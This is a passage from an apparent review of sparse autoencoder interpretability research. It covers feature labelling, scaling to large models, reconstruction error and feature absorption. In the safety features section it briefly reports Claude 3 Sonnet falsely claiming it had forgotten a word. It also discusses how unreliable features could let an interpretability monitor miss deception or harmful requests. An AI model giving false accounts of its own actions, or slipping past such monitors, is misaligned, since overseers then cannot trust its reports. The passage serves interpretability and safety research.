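Here z̄ᵢ is the strength of feature i in the Vanessa version and dᵢ is its direction. The formula adds only the change to the activation, so it doesn't alter the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Moving the model's predictions a given distance towards the Vanessa version took fewer SAE features than PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA.

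An SAE can fail to reconstruct a large part of a model's activations. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47, and the typical probability of the correct token fell from 4 percent to 2.5 percent.

### How a feature gets its meaning

Training an SAE produces feature directions but does not label them. As with neurons, the usual first step in labelling a feature is to read the texts that activate it most strongly. The next is to find which output tokens the feature promotes, by multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix. If the SAE was trained on MLP neurons, the direction is first multiplied by the MLP's output weights. The highest-scoring tokens were pieces of Arabic characters for the Arabic feature and strings such as AGT and GCC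 for the DNA feature.

Ablation tests whether these scores matter in practice. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model's predictions worse on Arabic text and slightly better on punctuation that other scripts share. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an apostrophe feature in Pythia, the prediction of "s" weakened most, as expected, since "s" often follows an apostrophe. Other apostrophe features covered contexts such as "don't" and "we'll".

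Steering means changing a feature's value and observing how the model's output changes. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and the text it generated matched their interpretation of the feature. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a common procedure with a feature for cats: encode the activation, increase that feature's entry in z, decode, and put the result back into the model. Unlike the formula above, this also replaces the rest of the activation with an imperfect copy, so some of the change in behaviour may come from reconstruction error.

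### Letting one model describe another

Nobody can interpret thousands of features by hand, so researchers turned to automated interpretation, a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model under study on 50,000 texts and select the 20 that activate a neuron most. A large language model, the explainer, reads some of these texts along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description. Another model, the simulator, uses the description to guess the activation on each token of some different texts. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

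Bills and colleagues also used a more direct test, replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to test the descriptions. It reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Low scores could mean that the neurons responded to several unrelated things, but they could also mean that GPT-4 described the neurons badly. Its descriptions were worse than those people wrote, and revising them using counterexamples raised the scores. In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147, while directions optimised for a high score averaged 0.718. This shows that easily described directions exist, but not that the model uses them.

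High scores can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues used Claude to run a similar procedure on their features, and repeated it on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. An SAE trained on the shuffled model had a higher median score than one trained on the real model. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", wherever it occurred, and that behaviour is very easy to describe and predict. Jermyn rated the real model's features higher, partly because his rubric also counted their effects on the output, which made no sense in the shuffled model.

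In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on 64 percent of the sentences they wrote to fit the descriptions, and the descriptions fitted 50 percent of the sentences that activated the neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

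Huang and colleagues show how an overly broad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the scoring texts are the neuron's top examples, which all contain "2000", and the other half are random texts, which rarely contain "2001". The simulator's mistake of predicting a response to "2001" therefore rarely affects the score. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between prompts, such as sentences asking for the year after a given year, and found no evidence that the model was using these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. This test is hard for a single neuron to pass, because a model may spread the same information over many neurons.

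### What the strongest examples leave out

Both neurons and SAE features have this problem, and most work on it since 2023 has tried to give the explainer a less selective set of examples. One remedy is to include weak activations, where the Arabic feature was much less reliable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical recent protocol. The explainer receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then tests the description on other texts, including some that don't activate the feature but do activate another with a similar direction.

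A feature's description can still be too broad if nobody tests it on similar text that doesn't activate the feature. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model agent proposes several explanations, writes texts to test them, measures the activations and revises the explanations. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, had labelled one feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The agent found that the feature responded specifically to "can't" and stayed inactive on "won't" and "don't". In layer 23 of the model GPT-OSS-20b, texts written from the original descriptions activated the intended features 12 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the agent's descriptions, although this comparison covers only ten features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead uses measured activations to train the explainer, and produces more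 specific descriptions than Neuronpedia's.

Top examples also cannot show where a feature fails to activate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such failures without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's activating texts, asked for ten more like them, and checked whether the feature was active on the new texts. Among 1,347 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B with excellent automated scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for actual examples. So about 6 percent of these well-described features fail to activate on much of the text their descriptions cover. The true share may be higher, because the test excluded rare features and those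 that need a long context. A monitor that relied on such features could miss harmful requests.

The texts that activate a feature may also give little idea of how it affects the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". They asked a language model to match descriptions to text that Gemma 2 had written while they steered it with one of three features. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature most led to the right choice about 49 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Descriptions based on the tokens that the feature promotes raised this to about 56 percent, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best.

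Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes a feature's inputs and outputs separately and tests each description. For 215 features with good descriptions of both, the input and output meanings differed in 70.7 percent of cases. Most of these pairs were closely related. One feature was active on tourism and promoted Malibu, Kauai and other destinations. A label based on its inputs isn't exactly wrong, but steering with the feature would produce place names. In 7 percent of cases there was no apparent connection. For example, a feature active on "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst".

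An accurate label may still apply to more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled and found that 82.1 percent shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers. Some of these may do the same thing at different depths, but we can't tell from the label.

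Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe features without using example texts. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a language model they trained to put such directions into words. With a 27-billion-parameter model and an early layer, the output agreed with Neuronpedia's label for about half of a broad sample of features. Agreement was much lower in late layers. Since Neuronpedia's labels come from the texts that activate each feature most strongly, disagreement doesn't prove that the new description is worse.

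Cost limits how widely researchers can use the more careful methods. The research group EleutherAI estimated that a simple pipeline using an open model could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Liu and colleagues' agent uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, so describing the same 1.5 million features would take more than a trillion tokens. The agent is practical for a few features that matter to an investigation, but most labels in a large dictionary still come from a single pass over example texts.

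## 2024 to 2026: scaling sparse autoencoders to large models

In 2023, sparse autoencoders worked on a one-layer transformer and two small Pythia models, but nobody knew whether they would work on the much larger models that people were using. Two reports in mid-2024 showed that they could. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described one with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

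### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They kept the ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty of the earlier work and trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, meaning that their squared error was at most 35 percent of the error from always outputting the average activation.

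One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and each time this feature had the highest average activation. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model produced text saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

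Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Holding the feature at a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Holding it at a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

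Templeton and colleagues tested whether these features merely duplicated neurons in earlier layers, which would have made the SAE pointless. They compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations from the descriptions, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. These random features were a fairer sample than the ones they discuss at length, which they had picked for being easy to interpret.

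The researchers also searched for features related to safety, and found ones for security vulnerabilities, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and hiding one's strength. Several of these changed the model's behaviour as expected. For instance, turning up the feature for unsafe code made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things.

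Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these features. Ordinary training text includes many stories about liars, and representing the idea of lying is different from lying. The researchers wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. To learn why some concepts lacked features, they checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Concepts that were common in the training text almost always had their own feature, while rare ones usually did not.

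The cutoff depended on the number of working features in the dictionary, meaning those that still activated. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by that number. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so its cutoff was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working features.

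Larger dictionaries also need more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is roughly proportional to features multiplied by tokens, so a dictionary ten times larger would then take a hundred times as much compute.

A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But there would be no single New York City feature to find or monitor. Instead of enlarging the dictionary, researchers can change the training data or objective so that rare concepts count for more. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss such methods, which require researchers to decide beforehand which rare material matters.

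### How far a larger dictionary helps

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream, from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. They also trained many smaller ones to measure how the reconstruction error depends on the number of features in the dictionary, n, and the number active on each token, k. For SAEs trained until they stopped improving, they fitted this formula:

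error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is the share of the variance that the SAE does not explain. Working the formula out for a few sizes gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

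The 16-million row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest SAE to that point. The last row comes from the second term of the formula, which does not depend on n. According to this fit, no dictionary, however large, would explain the activations completely with so few active features. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit, and suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

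Reducing the error also takes more and more compute. The number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary of n features grew roughly as n^0.65, so total compute grew as about n^1.65, and a dictionary ten times larger needed about 45 times as much compute. This is less than the hundredfold increase above, but Gao and colleagues note that the trend can't continue indefinitely, because each feature would eventually have almost no data to learn from. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

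A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error without being useful. An infinitely large one could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly with that feature alone, without revealing any structure. Gao and colleagues therefore used other tests too, including whether a single feature could predict the right label in 61 classification tasks. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests, but a large share of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not fit one clear meaning.

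### Choosing which features are active

The sparsity penalty of the first SAEs causes shrinkage because the same mechanism both chooses which features are active and estimates their strengths. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used several designs that separate these two tasks.

A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to switch features on or off and another to compute their strengths. The sparsity penalty applies to the switching part, so it does not reduce the strengths.

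A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold. Encoder values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with a direct penalty on the number of active features. This penalty has no useful gradient, so they approximated one for values close to the threshold.

Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that a penalty causes, and the researcher can choose L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. Its main drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK instead sets a total for a whole batch, so some tokens can have more features than others. After training, it uses a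 fixed threshold, so a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose that a dictionary has four features, and that the encoder computes the values 3.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for one token and 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 0.2 for another:

| Design | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with 0.5 subtracted | 2.5, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.3, 1.0, 0 |
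| TopK, two per token | 3.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, four in total | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0 |

A plain ReLU can set weak activations to zero only by subtracting from the strong ones too. TopK leaves strong activations intact, but it keeps a fixed number per token, so it can drop a value of 1.5 on one token while keeping 0.9 on another. BatchTopK avoids this by selecting the largest values across a whole batch, though it applies the same cutoff to every feature. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, so it can keep a value of 0.9 for a feature whose activations are usually lower.

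In Gao and colleagues' tests, all the newer designs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and error than the original. TopK did best overall, with Gated SAEs close behind. Lieberum and colleagues preferred JumpReLU, which they considered slightly better and which lets the number of active features vary. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that results were mixed when they compared it with JumpReLU on the model's loss.

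Researchers still have to choose how many features should be active, although nobody knows the right number for a real language model. A bad choice can do more harm than the wrong SAE design. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features, where the number of active features varied between inputs. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the features when k, the number it allows to be active, was set to 20, but only 23.4 percent when k was set to 50.

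### Dead features

Researchers usually count a feature as dead if it has been inactive for the last 10 million tokens. Features die because of how the encoder sets values to zero. If a feature's value is negative on every token, ReLU outputs zero each time and passes back no gradient, so training cannot repair it. With TopK, the same happens to a feature that is never among the k largest.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a new training procedure that left less than 1 percent of features dead in smaller models. Among other changes, it increased the sparsity penalty gradually from zero at the start of training. With Claude 3 Sonnet, however, the share of dead features rose to about 2 percent in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which had 34 million features. Most of the compute for the largest dictionary therefore went into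 features that were never active.

Gao and colleagues found up to 90 percent dead features when they took no countermeasures. They made two changes that reduced the share to 7 percent in their largest SAE. First, they set each feature's encoder vector at the start to point the same way as its decoder vector, so that every feature begins by responding to the direction it writes. Second, they added another term to the loss:

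extra loss = (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and ê is a reconstruction of e from the dead features with the largest encoder values, typically the top 512. The extra term gives dead features a gradient and moves them towards what the working features miss. It increases computation by about 10 percent. The Qwen Team at Alibaba used the same term in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and reported a negligible number of dead features in almost all its SAEs. Dead features now seem manageable, at least in dictionaries of ordinary size, though a feature that is sometimes active is not necessarily meaningful.

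### One dictionary for every layer

Anthropic and OpenAI each studied a single layer. Tracing a computation through a model requires SAEs for many layers, and often for the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs at all of these sites in every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and trained others on three layers of the 27B version. The main release, in August 2024, had more than 400 SAEs, which together had over 30 million features, though many of these probably overlap. Including versions with different sparsity levels, there were more than 2,000 SAEs.

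Gemma Scope used over 20 percent as much compute as the training of GPT-3. It also needed a lot of storage, because although an SAE is small and trains quickly, it needs billions of activations from the language model. Saving 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes of disk space, and the whole project used about 20,000 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

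In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended the collection to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This took about 110 petabytes of storage, and the tools together have over a trillion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for every layer and sub-layer, and sparse networks that imitate the MLP blocks. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training penalized features that are active too often and used a version of the Matryoshka method, which is meant to stop specific features from taking over part of a general feature's role.

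Alibaba researchers produced two collections of sparse autoencoders in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presented Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a collection for models tuned to follow instructions.

| Collection | Models | Places covered | Design | Features per SAE |
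|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, nine layers of 8B | Attention, MLP and residual stream | JumpReLU | 16,000 or 65,000 for the 1.7B model |

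These collections cover every layer of dense models with up to 27 billion parameters, and of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Coverage of larger open models is thinner. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced additions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *The Residual Stream*. Only the developers of the leading commercial models have access to those models' activations. Anthropic, for example, used SAE features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

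The open dictionaries are also much smaller than those of 2024. *Qwen-Scope* has about 80,000 features per layer for its 27-billion-parameter model, roughly 1/200 of the number Gao and colleagues used for one layer of GPT-4. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies, a concept would need to appear about once in 80,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature, which would exclude most people, places and technical subjects. However, the largest dictionaries are not necessarily the most practical. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to one set of these SAEs, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features over a million.

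A complete description of a large model looks out of reach with current methods. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

### What a small error does to a model

When researchers replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, they often report the percentage of loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline:

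loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, but replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with only 10 percent of the compute.

Both figures can be true because the percentage is measured against setting the residual stream to zero, which makes the model's predictions very poor. Suppose a model's loss is 2.00, and it rises to 12.00 when the residual stream is set to zero but only to 2.18 when the SAE's reconstruction is used instead. The rise of 0.18 is 1.8 percent of 10, so the SAE recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. A far worse model with a loss of 3.00 would still score 90 percent.

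Compute gives a stricter comparison because the same reduction in loss takes more compute as a model gets better. Early in training, a model learns common words and grammar, which lowers the loss a lot. Later it learns rarer facts and skills, each of which helps on only a few tokens. In the example, lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.00 might take a tenfold increase in compute. An SAE that raises the loss back to 2.18 would then cancel the benefit of 90 percent of the total compute. For the same reason, an increase of 0.5 is more serious for a model with a loss of 1.5 than for one with a loss of 4.5.

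The compute equivalent is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how the loss of similar models depends on their training compute. It also measures average loss rather than particular abilities. A model with an SAE inserted may not behave like a smaller model, and could lose some abilities while keeping others.

These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Inserting SAEs at several layers can do more damage, because each one receives activations that the previous ones have already distorted. The damage also depends on where in the layer the SAE is inserted. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the share of unexplained variance was similar. A single block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error overall. In Qwen3-1.7B, however,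 He and colleagues found that SAEs on attention outputs preserved the model's performance worst. They recorded these outputs at a later point in the block than Lieberum and colleagues did, which may explain some of the difference.

Newer designs still have reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured released SAEs on Wikipedia text in November 2026. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, one Gemma Scope SAE with about 38 active features left 23 percent of the variance unexplained, and another with about 76 left 19 percent unexplained.

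*Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* studies the part of an SAE's reconstruction error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. A slower and more thorough search for the best feature strengths reduced this part only very slightly, so most of it does not come from the encoder's quick estimate of those strengths. Predictions based on an SAE at an earlier layer reduced it more. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead changes the language model slightly so that inserting the SAE harms its performance less, but the features then describe a slightly different model.

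When steering a model, researchers can avoid the damage from reconstruction error by adding only the change in a feature to the model's original activations, as Templeton and colleagues did. But the error remains unexplained, and it could contain what a safety check is meant to rule out.

### Too many activations to read

Even a perfect SAE would produce more information than anyone could read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token conversation produces 100,000 activations at a single layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) put the number for one transcript at thousands to millions. Many of these features concern grammar or particular words, which investigators are rarely looking for.

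The most active features are not always the ones that most affect a model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model should complete with "Sacramento". Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California mattered for the answer but ranked only 70th and 97th by strength. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. Ranking features by a gradient-based estimate of their effect identified eight of those ten. Another way to narrow the search is to compare two sets of prompts, one with the property of interest and one without, and keep the features whose activity differs between them.

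Feature labels are another bottleneck. EleutherAI tested whether a language model could use them to predict which features would be active on a given text. The model identified fewer than half of the active features and correctly ruled out 90 percent of the inactive ones. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, it would wrongly mark about 10,000 as active, when perhaps only 50 or 100 really were. EleutherAI estimated that the model would need to rule out closer to 99.9 percent of inactive features to generate coherent text from such predictions.

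Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to reduce the number of activations instead. Their turn-averaged SAE averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one conversation turn (a single message from the user or the assistant) and describes that average with one set of features. For a 500-token message with 100 features per token, this reduces the number of activations from 50,000 to 100.

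Researchers trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what someone checking the model would want to know.

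Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two methods on a larger set of messages. In the first test, it had to pick the right message out of ten using only a list of that message's active features. It succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary ones, which often referred to specific words in the message. In the second test, it chose which list described the message more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged features 77 percent of the time. Anthropic presented these results as preliminary.

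Averaging suits properties that last through a whole message, such as its tone or whether the answer is wrong, better than it suits brief events. If a direction has a strength of 10 on one token and is absent from the other 999, its strength in the average is 0.01, and the SAE will probably miss it. An investigator could use turn-averaged features to find suspicious messages and then study those messages token by token.

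## 2024 to 2026: whether the learned features are the model's own units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs do not find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Many researchers had hoped that they would. Low reconstruction error does not show that a set is canonical, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Researchers have instead checked whether the features stay the same when the dictionary size, the random starting weights or the training text changes. They have also compared the features with ones that involve little or no learning.

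### Splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower features often replace a single broader one, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, where one feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, since a researcher can find both features and use them together.

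Splitting raises the question of which level of detail the model itself uses. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* describes how to break features down further by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into science, famous, German, astronomy, energy and "starts with E", so a feature with a clear meaning may still have meaningful parts. However, the result doesn't show that the model itself builds Einstein from those parts. If the model had a separate Einstein direction that lay close to the directions for scientists and Germans, a second SAE might break it down in much the same way.

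### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a more harmful kind of splitting. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe can read its first letter from the activation. Instead, a feature that responds to forms of "short" is active, and it also carries the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

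The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when active. An SAE can rebuild the activation for "short" exactly in two ways:

| Features active on "short" | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One feature that combines both directions | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

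The second way lowers the sparsity penalty every time "short" occurs, and it never raises the loss elsewhere, because "short" always starts with S. The combined feature replaces the plain "short" feature, so the dictionary doesn't need an extra entry. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but combining the two features lets it use another feature within its limit of k.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were active independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the other two.

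They then tested whether Gemma uses the "short" feature to identify the first letter. The feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as active on this token, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream. Ablating it weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

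They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure undercounts it, because it ignores cases where the general feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorbed part. But the tests used spelling, which is an unusually strict hierarchy, so they don't show how often absorption affects looser concepts such as deception. If absorption does affect them, a monitor that watches a general deception feature could miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features. Absorption might also explain some of the cases in which Tian and colleagues found a well-described feature inactive on text that fitted its description.

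### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. Each has to rebuild the activation by itself:

loss = Σᵢ ‖h − ĥᵢ‖²

Here ĥᵢ is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ features, and the sizes m₁, m₂ and so on increase up to the full dictionary. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features, with one reconstruction from the first 512, another from the first 1,536, and so on.

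Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 512 features and "short" comes later. If the general feature is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary misses both parts of the activation instead of one, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Absorption would reduce the penalty by only 0.59λ, or about 0.06 for λ = 0.1, so it now raises the total loss. This protection depends on the general feature entering at an earlier level than the specific one. If they enter at the same level, every nested dictionary contains both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as before.

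*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are the best or nearly the best at locating a concept in a few features and at removing a chosen concept, and that they do not get worse with larger dictionaries. The paper also notes that nesting does not fully solve the problems of SAEs and, in particular, does not guarantee that another training run will produce the same features.

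### The same data, different features

If an SAE finds the model's own units, it should learn nearly the same features whatever random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

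To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature of one with a feature of the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature with a similarity of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 45°. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

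In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were rarely active, and on average they were harder to describe, but some had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A researcher with only one SAE can therefore miss an interpretable feature by chance.

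Overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. It was higher among ReLU SAEs than among TopK SAEs, and earlier work had found over 90 percent agreement between small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features lowered it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not necessarily the only one.

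Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recurred across seeds accounted for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but they lay in subspaces that did recur. A subspace is a flat region, such as a plane, within the larger space. One SAE might represent a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another might use two diagonals. Their individual features would not match, even though the plane was the same. If this is typical, a group of features may be a safer unit of study than a single one.

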